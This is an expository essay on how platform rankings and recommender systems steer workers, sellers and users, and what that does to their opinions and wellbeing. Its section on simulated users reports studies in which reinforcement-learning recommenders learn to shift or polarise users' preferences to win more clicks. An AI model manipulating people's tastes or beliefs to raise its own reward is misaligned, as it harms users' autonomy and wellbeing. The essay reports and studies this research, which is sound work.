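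Facebook provides some evidence that people do respond. In 2018 it changed its feed, which D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret as giving more weight to active engagement and increasing personalisation. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal company documents in which European political parties complained that the change had pushed them towards negative posts. The team running one Polish party's accounts estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative. A party has an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its tone, but the team did attribute the shift to a specific change in ranking, and most figures on online hostility can't be linked to one.

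### Demotion as a penalty

A platform can also discourage people from making a kind of content by demoting it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that posts tend to get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the site's rules, wherever the company draws the line. Banning more posts would only move the line. His answer was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line, so that approaching it would no longer bring more engagement.

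The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie calls this kind of policy "reduction" and treats it as a form of content moderation, alongside removing posts. Authors are less likely to notice reduction than removal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for breaking the law or their own rules, but authors get no explanation when a post merely receives a low score.

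Although penalties normally deter people who know about them, secret demotion can also change behavior, because people who suspect it become cautious in general. The media scholar Taina Bucher, writing about Facebook in 2012, called this the "threat of invisibility". She contrasted Facebook users, who adapt because they fear that nobody will see them, with the inmates in Michel Foucault's account of a prison, who behave well because a guard might be watching them. On TikTok, many users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe the system hides videos containing "kill", and this belief changes how they write even if it is wrong.

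Platforms can reasonably argue for some secrecy, because spammers would use a published rule to stay just inside it. This argument is weaker for workers, whom the company knows by name and whose income is at stake. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on a system that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to decide which riders could book shifts. As Simet and Bacciarelli describe the case, riders who missed work lost access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. The court found this unlawful. Deliveroo hadn't forbidden strikes, but riders who went on strike could expect less work afterwards.

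### Is a reward for good service control?

Customers ordinarily pay more for better work. A restaurant with good food fills its tables, and nobody says its customers control the cook. On this view, a rating or ranking only collects customers' preferences and passes them on. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, defended surge fares this way: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." A driver can turn down a bonus, and a hotel that won't cut its price can sell rooms through its own website.

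The opposing answer is that one company writes the formula for a ranking and can change it overnight, whereas no single diner sets the price of a meal. A cook who offends one customer still has the others, but a driver whose standing with Uber falls may lose access to all of its passengers at once. The company also decides what counts as good service. Passengers benefit from a clean car and a safe driver. A 90 percent acceptance rate helps the company keep waiting times short, but it doesn't measure how well the driver treats passengers.

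Both answers can be true of the same reward, since a price is also a means of control when one party sets it and the other has nowhere else to sell. Uber's surge fares are better described as control. A seller in an ordinary market may hold out for a better price, but according to Rosenblat and Stark, when a passenger complained that a driver had cancelled a trip to wait for a surge, Uber warned the driver that more complaints could lead to deactivation. Uber wanted surge fares to draw drivers to where it needed them, without drivers holding out for those fares.

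Expedia's hotel ranking works more like an ordinary market. It mostly rewards something guests want for its own sake, hotels can sell elsewhere, and they know that a lower price helps their ranking. The case for calling it control is stronger when Expedia ranks hotels lower for charging less on their own sites.

Individually tailored rewards are harder to defend as market prices. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors that the company's focus is "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behaviour. This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or offering less to a driver who has shown that she will accept less. She would have trouble finding out, because she can't see what other drivers were offered.

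## Lasting influence: when a feed changes what people follow and think

Hotels and drivers adapt to a ranking on purpose because their income depends on it. Readers and viewers can change too, usually without meaning to. Someone who opens an app for recipes may start following three political commentators and, a year later, hold opinions she picked up from them.

### Three kinds of effect

A feed can affect what people do now, which accounts they follow and habits they keep, and what they believe or want. Suppose a feed starts showing a man cycling videos, and he watches some that evening. If he also follows two cycling channels, he will keep seeing their videos even if the system stops recommending the subject. If he comes to think his city should close streets to cars, he will still think so after he deletes the app.

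Researchers can measure people's current behavior from clicks alone. To learn whether that behavior lasts, they have to change the ranking and see whether it continues. Beliefs are harder to measure because people click on things they disagree with, so researchers have to ask them what they think. The search experiments on undecided voters did ask, but only minutes after participants had finished reading.

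An effect can also last because of a change in the system rather than in the person. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest, shown between 1 and 5 a.m. During the week of the campaign, users who got the boost spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night than a control group, and their overall use rose by 2.18 percent. The increase persisted for weeks after the boost ended.

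Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the system went on recommending celebrities. If they are right, the viewers' tastes didn't change. A rise in clicks on a topic therefore doesn't prove that anyone has come to like it more.

### Why it can pay to change the user

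Suppose a system can show a woman 20 items, each on topic A or topic B. She clicks on topic A 30 percent of the time, however often she sees it. She clicks on topic B 20 percent of the time at first, but each showing raises that chance by 5 percentage points, up to 60 percent.

| Showings so far | Expected clicks if all were A | Expected clicks if all were B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
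| 10 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

A system built to maximise the chance of the next click will show A every time, because A's chance is 30% and B's starts at 20%. A system built to maximise clicks over all 20 showings will show B, because B changes her tastes and so gets 10.2 clicks instead of 6. This can happen even if nothing in the system's code refers to her tastes.

Engineers control how far ahead such a system plans with a number called the discount factor, written γ. The system maximises

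r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the expected number of clicks from the first showing, r₂ from the second, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If it is 0.5, each click is worth half as much as one a showing earlier, and A still wins, by 0.60 to 0.50. At 0.9, B wins by 3.83 to 2.64.

The arithmetic is the same whether topic B is chamber music or conspiracy theories. People acquire many good tastes through repeated exposure, and someone introduced to chamber music this way would benefit. The concern is that a system rewarded for clicks will favour whichever taste produces the most clicks, which may not be one she would have chosen. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern in 2019 about recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

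### Experiments on simulated users

A program that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that it could make the audience easier to predict by changing people's interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. They also showed that rewarding the program only for its next prediction does not always prevent this.

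Their simplest demonstration is a game with many rounds. In each round, a program can "defect", which earns it half a point more now, or "cooperate", which earns it a full point more in the next round. Programs trained to maximise only the current round's score defected, as intended. But when Krueger and colleagues trained many programs side by side and kept replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, the programs often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate scored better later, so they were copied. Selection had favoured planning ahead even though each program's training ignored the future. A company may do something similar when it tests several versions of a ranking for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement.

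The same training method also made a simulated news recommender more accurate and made its users' interests drift further and faster. The effect appeared only in programs that were already right more than 60 percent of the time.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes move towards whatever they expect to see more of. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead, and built a third that planned ahead but lost points for recommendations users would have disliked without the system's influence.

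| Recommender | Engagement, given the tastes users ended up with | Value by the tastes they started with | Value by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, using recommendations that users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty reduced the planner's engagement by about 30 percent.

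It isn't obvious which tastes to judge a change by. A woman who has learned to love opera is wasting her evenings if we judge by the tastes she started with. Carroll and colleagues accept that people's preferences change anyway, so they also estimated how tastes would develop under random recommendations. This is only a rough stand-in for change without a recommender's influence, since nobody gets random recommendations in real life. They present both the starting tastes and this estimate as ways to flag changes that need a closer look.

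*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a program that learned a more disturbing strategy. The program recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research into social media users, that seeing articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side. With a left-wing user, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what she clicked on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed her left-wing ones, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and didn't use the strategy on centrists because its recommendations couldn't change their preferences.

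A crude strategy of recommending ten random articles and then sticking with the most successful source earned about as many clicks as the polarising one. Yet the program learned the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

The simulated people in these studies changed in the ways the researchers had programmed, and Carroll's team deliberately chose a setting in which a system would do better by altering people's tastes. The results show what a system may learn to do if real people change in the same ways.

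### Whether real systems do this

Companies use recommender systems that plan ahead. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube that compared the existing ranking, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that maximised total engagement over several days. YouTube has since fully launched a ranking method designed for long-term rewards, according to *Learned Ranking Function* (2024). Cai (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describes a system used by the Chinese video app Kuaishou that is designed to shorten the time between a user's visits.

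*RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared a system planning over a whole session with one that optimized only for the next reaction. Planning over the session increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and views of ten seconds or longer by 15.81 percent.

A test at Spotify comes closest to the choice between topics A and B. The long-term system in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) mostly recommended different shows from the usual system. Fewer people tried the shows it recommended, but the listening time tracked over the next 60 days was about 80 percent higher. The system achieved this by estimating how "sticky" each show was, meaning how much people who try it go on listening. That doesn't require changing anyone's taste. Play counts can't be used to tell whether someone still listening after two months acquired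 a liking for the show or would have liked it all along.

Some companies try to influence which accounts people keep returning to. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system designed to strengthen viewers' long-term ties to particular creators. The system raised revenue from live streams on the app Kwai by 38.64 percent, but raised average watch time in Kuaishou's ordinary video feed by only 0.131 percent.

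None of these tests reports what users wanted before and after. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice, and results about watch time don't measure it either. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, divide the question into three links. What people engage with affects what the system shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found some evidence for each link, though the effects were often small, but no study that followed real users through all three.

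Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test: a system exploits its influence over users if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. Outsiders can't run that comparison, but a company could approximate it. It could randomly assign some users to a system that plans ahead and others to one that doesn't, then show both groups the same randomly chosen items after several months. If the groups liked different items, the choice of system must have caused the difference.

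### Switching X's ranking on and off

Researchers have better evidence on the simpler question of whether a real feed changes what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X had no part in the study. The main results come from 4,965 people who completed a survey at the end.

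At the start, 76 percent of participants were using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent were using the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one measuring the effect of turning the ranking on for people who had used the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of turning it off for people who had used the ranked feed.

| Outcome | Switching on (percentage points) | Switching off (percentage points) |
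|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Put the policy issues Republicans stress first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are larger than chance would easily produce, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02. That part of the study had three times as many people, so a reversal of 0.12 would almost certainly have shown up.

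Party identification didn't change in either direction, and neither did affective polarisation, the hostility between parties that researchers usually measure by asking how warmly people feel towards each party's supporters. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure.

To find out what caused the change, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3 percent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, while posts by news organisations were 58 percent less common. Still, over half of the posts in the ranked feed came from entertainment accounts.

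People who switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their *chronological* feeds than in those of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues think switching off had so little effect because users still followed accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

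The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately because it didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed. Opinions may also outlast the posts that inspired them, regardless of which accounts people follow. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The contrast between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who opt out of a default may differ in ways a survey doesn't measure.

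As with the 2024 audit of X, none of this shows intent. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the site. Their results describe X as it was in 2023, before the company changed its weights.

### Changing which posts people see

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence pointed to no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The users spent less time on the sites and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or their hostility towards the other party.

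The Meta experiment only switched ranking off, and doing so on X had no detectable effect either. The Meta result is therefore equally compatible with the ranked feed having influenced people years earlier or never having influenced them. Nobody has published an experiment that switched ranking on for Facebook users.

Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted one kind of post instead. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their ranked feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and marked posts that expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

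The experiment lasted ten days. After three days without changes, the researchers moved the marked posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as low as 0.2 degrees. People who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference was gone by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues asked about the other party the day after the study, so their results don't show how long the change in feeling lasted.

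The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new ways of ranking on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The experiment lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Each participant got one of these or the ordinary ranking:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion.
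- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable news sources of varied political leanings.

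On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. All five rankings had estimated reductions in hostility, but only those for *Add News* (0.044) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) were individually statistically significant.

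This evidence is tentative because the average effect was only just statistically significant and was one of ten main outcomes. A study that tests ten independent outcomes has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if nothing has changed. But Stray and colleagues had named hostility as an outcome before they saw the data, and their result resembles Piccardi's.

Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2. The researchers don't know why X was different. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X's ordinary feed may have become so infuriating that people were glad of a break. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the sites under the new rankings, especially with *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*.

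Stafford infers from the five results that the platforms' own rankings tend to polarise, and that most alternatives would be better. But the researchers picked these five alternatives because they expected them to do some good, so the results are weak evidence about alternatives in general.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Opinions on policy and news | Hostility between parties |
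|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranking switched off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Ranking switched off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Ranking switched on | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | Not a main outcome | About 2 degrees down or up |
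| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Not a main outcome | 1.5 degrees down |

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The two experiments that switched off a ranking found no effect on attitudes. Hostility fell only when researchers selected posts for qualities thought to feed or calm it. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's article announcing its results, also says they differ from those of the Meta studies because the Meta studies tested other changes, such as chronological feeds and fewer shared posts.

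The outcomes also differ in how easily they change. Someone who has never thought much about Ukraine's president can change her mind about him within a few weeks, but her feelings about the other party may go back to childhood. X's ranked feed showed Democrats and Republicans more posts from activists on their own side, but apparently not enough to change how they felt about each other in seven weeks.

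### Whether effects this small matter

The rankings made people 1.5 degrees warmer towards the other party, a change nobody would notice in a friend. Stray and colleagues point out that hostility in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so their rankings reversed some two and a half years of it. That comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because the rankings undid only a sixteenth of the 24-degree rise over the whole period.

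A small average effect can still involve many people. Suppose 20 million of a country's 100 million voters respond to a feed as the X participants did. If 5 percent of them change their minds on some question, that is a million people, or 1 percent of the electorate. They wouldn't necessarily vote differently, however, and the X experiment found no change in party loyalty.

The X data give a reason to doubt that the effect builds up over the years. Of the people who had switched to the ranked feed seven weeks earlier, 40.9 percent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41.0 percent of those who had been using the ranked feed all along. The two groups' answers on policy priorities and the Trump investigations were also within about two points of each other. The groups aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that most of the effect arrives within weeks and then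 levels off. If so, a platform would influence people more by changing what its ranking promotes than by keeping the same ranking for years. Such a change would reach everyone on the default feed at once.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. The browser extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less hostile also tend to share posts that are less hostile, which then affects their friends. Politicians and journalists might change their tone if a calmer tone brought them more readers, as Polish parties reported becoming more negative after Facebook's 2018 change. These expectations are reasonable, though a platform's users as a whole may respond less than volunteers who agreed to install research software.

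Averages also hide differences between people. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest that a feed may have little effect on most people but a large effect on a few. A study of several thousand users could easily miss this pattern.

Experiments on individuals can't detect changes in a debate as a whole either. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) built a statistical model of how Italian Twitter users shared posts by politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, and used it to simulate a chronological feed. Under the simulated feed, users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more, in every month studied. The model covers who shares whom, not what anyone believes, and it tends to overstate how divided the debate was. But it shows how a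 feed could reorganise a country's political conversation without changing any one user's survey answers.

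## Wellbeing: whether people are better off for being steered

A feed that changes what people read, follow and think may still be good for them. Companies that rank by engagement can argue that people click on what they like, so a feed that gets more clicks must be giving them more of what they like. This argument assumes that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference.

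The assumption that people want what they choose works well for many purchases. Someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a case where the assumption may fail. A party guest sits next to a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If it had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

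### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing what the impulsive self is like. The model measures the user's benefit by the reflective self's standards.

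Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

At first the reflective self is interested. This lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps her scrolling for another p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts together gives

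items seen = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the company makes its feed more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0, because she no longer opens the app | 0 |

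Her visits nearly double in length while her benefit almost disappears. At a moreishness of 0.95, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stays away. The company's engineers see a heavy user who suddenly quit for no apparent reason. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest visits gives the user no net benefit.

But longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If the company leaves moreishness at 0 and finds better videos, so that the user's reflective self wants 19 instead of 10, her benefit rises to 19. The company records 19 items per visit in both cases. Even if it cares only about its users' happiness, it can't tell a benefit of 19 from a benefit of 1 by the length of visits alone. The model excludes advertising revenue to show that the problem doesn't depend on greed.

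Moreish items may also be better. If v rises from 2 to 3 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit rises from 10 to a peak of nearly 15 when p is about 0.68, then falls to zero when p is about 0.95. Up to the peak, a company that pursues engagement also helps the user.

One can object that the reflective self isn't always the better judge. Someone may plan to spend her evenings on documentaries but get more out of the comedies she actually watches. The model rules out this possibility by assumption and also assumes that a user can predict how much she will gain from a visit.

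### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) gives the general difficulty its name. A company wants to know something about people's minds, such as what they like, but it only has records of what they did, so it has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. Sonar involves a similar inference. It measures how long an echo takes to return, and turning that time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels through water. Inferring a mental state from clicks likewise requires some psychology, because people also act on impulse, out of habit or when they are tired.

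Collecting more clicks improves predictions of what people will click on next, but it doesn't solve the problem of working out what they want.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's best evidence comes from a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, Facebook's feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. Yet when the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure made people's choices more biased. The feed had probably learned from quick, unthinking reactions, and so ranked down posts from friends whom users had deliberately chosen.

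Search engineers have partly solved one inversion problem. They know that people click more on results near the top, so they give those clicks less weight. For feeds, Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing quick reactions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. They also suggest asking a small sample of users what they want and applying the answers to similar users and posts.

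### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 Twitter users each rate two sets of tweets: the first ten that the ranked feed would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The researchers collected the tweets in February 2023 and mixed the two sets in random order. One question was whether the user wanted to see tweets like the one shown.

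Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is enough to move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a tweet down to about the 43rd percentile. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, even though it chose political tweets they said they would rather not see.

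Anger may explain why. The people who wrote the ranked political tweets came across as much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and readers felt angrier too (by 0.37). Across all topics, readers of the ranked tweets reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build each participant a third feed from the ten tweets that person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own party became rarer, while attacks on the other party remained about as common. In the Facebook study, by contrast, asking people what they wanted had reduced the bias against other groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly a considered preference, unlike the reflex behind the racial and religious bias.

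The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. And the study measured what people thought of tweets, which isn't the same as wellbeing, since a reader may be glad to have seen news that upset her.

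### Filtering out toxic posts

If people dislike angry posts, hiding those posts should make people feel better. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. Software estimated what share of human raters would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid everything with an estimated share above one third. For the control group, it hid either nothing or a random selection of posts, which let the researchers separate the effect of seeing fewer toxic posts from the effect of seeing fewer posts in general.

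Before the experiment, there were reasons to expect that removing insults could make readers feel better or worse. The world might seem kinder without them. But quarrels also show readers that other people are around and care about the same things, and seeing others behave badly may help readers think better of themselves.

After six weeks, the people with the filter had worse symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations. That is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points. The effect is about half as large as the improvement another trial found from an AI therapy app. Symptoms were still higher at twelve weeks. Hiding posts at random had no such effect.

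Loneliness probably explains part of the harm. It rose by 0.34 standard deviations, more than any other outcome the researchers measured. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances, perhaps because removing a friend's rude post also removes news about the friend. It appeared among heavy users of Facebook and X but hardly at all among heavy users of Reddit, where people gather around topics. It was also larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents, and most of the political posts that the filter removed came from the reader's own side.

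This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds. The main result also needs to be replicated, because the analysis included only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though similar numbers dropped out with and without the filter. All the participants used social media on a desktop computer.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms put a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, and treat posts from friends more leniently than posts from public figures. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They measured the effect on readers, and toxic posts also harm their targets.

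This result complicates the case for ranking posts by users' survey answers instead of their clicks. A platform that removed toxic posts because users said they disliked them would have made those users feel worse. An earlier experiment with a similar extension found that hiding toxic posts also reduces engagement, so engagement and mental health moved in the same direction here. In the post-ranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw less hostility felt less angry while scrolling, but the two findings are compatible because the same post can make someone both angrier and less lonely.

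### Why the bedtime reminders backfired

The celebrity videos urging people to go to bed were also supposed to help users, but late-night use rose by almost 15 percent, even though the intervention was small. In the 2022 campaign, the platform slightly raised the videos' ranking scores and stopped doing so for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Each user therefore received at most one boosted video, on an app that typically shows people about 400 videos a day.

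Luo and colleagues report that 18.5 percent of users in the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the boost affected only people who saw a reminder because of it, their late-night use must have risen by about 93 percent.

According to Luo and colleagues, one video had such a large effect because a viewer's reaction to it revealed an interest that the system had missed. The new recommendations suited her better, so she watched more, which gave the system more evidence. The system kept what it had learned after the campaign ended. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference faded, but late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

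The researchers couldn't look inside the system, so they inferred all this from changes in people's feeds. Games, anime and sports, which fans of celebrity videos also tended to watch, took up a larger share of recommendations, while books and news took up a smaller one. In general, the more closely a subject was linked to celebrity videos, the more its share grew. On almost every subject, viewers also became more likely to watch the videos the system recommended, which suggests it had become better at choosing individual videos.

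The celebrities might instead have made viewers like the whole app more. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule this out, but viewers would then probably have watched more live streams too, which the short-video system doesn't recommend. Their viewing of live streams didn't change.

By the standard of revealed preference, the campaign made its viewers better off, because it gave them videos they were keener to watch. But the study didn't measure sleep or mood. Viewers may have found more videos they valued or more they couldn't resist, and usage records would look the same in both cases. Someone who had meant to be asleep by one o'clock was probably worse off.

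### Leaving a platform altogether

In the best-known experiments on social media and wellbeing, people deactivate their accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues summarise two of them, both by Allcott and colleagues. Four weeks without Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Deactivating it before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06. Effects of this size would move a person from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 54th.

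These trials can show whether people feel better without the platform, but not how much of the difference is due to ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook also stops seeing its advertisements and her family's photos, loses her group chats, and gets back the time she spent there. Some of these changes may be good for her and others bad, and the trial measures only their combined effect.

Facebook's early history is one reason to doubt that ranking is the main cause of social media's harm to wellbeing. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so most of this harm came before it had a feed to rank. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that students suffered from comparing themselves with others, which they could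 do by looking at profiles.

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to change the ranking and let people keep their accounts. The seven-week X experiment and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both did this and detected no effect on wellbeing.

Deactivation trials also remove one person from a platform while her friends stay. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters. Suppose a student's wellbeing, measured in dollars, is 0 if nobody uses TikTok, −10 if everyone does, and −60 if everyone except her does, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. She would pay $10 for TikTok to disappear. But she would want $50 to give up her account while everyone else kept theirs, and an economist who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that TikTok makes her $50 better off.

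Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real money at stake. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited their users. When the researchers also counted the harm that each person's use does to people who stay off the platform, the benefit became a loss. They call this a "product market trap". Students' social lives may depend on these apps more than most people's do.

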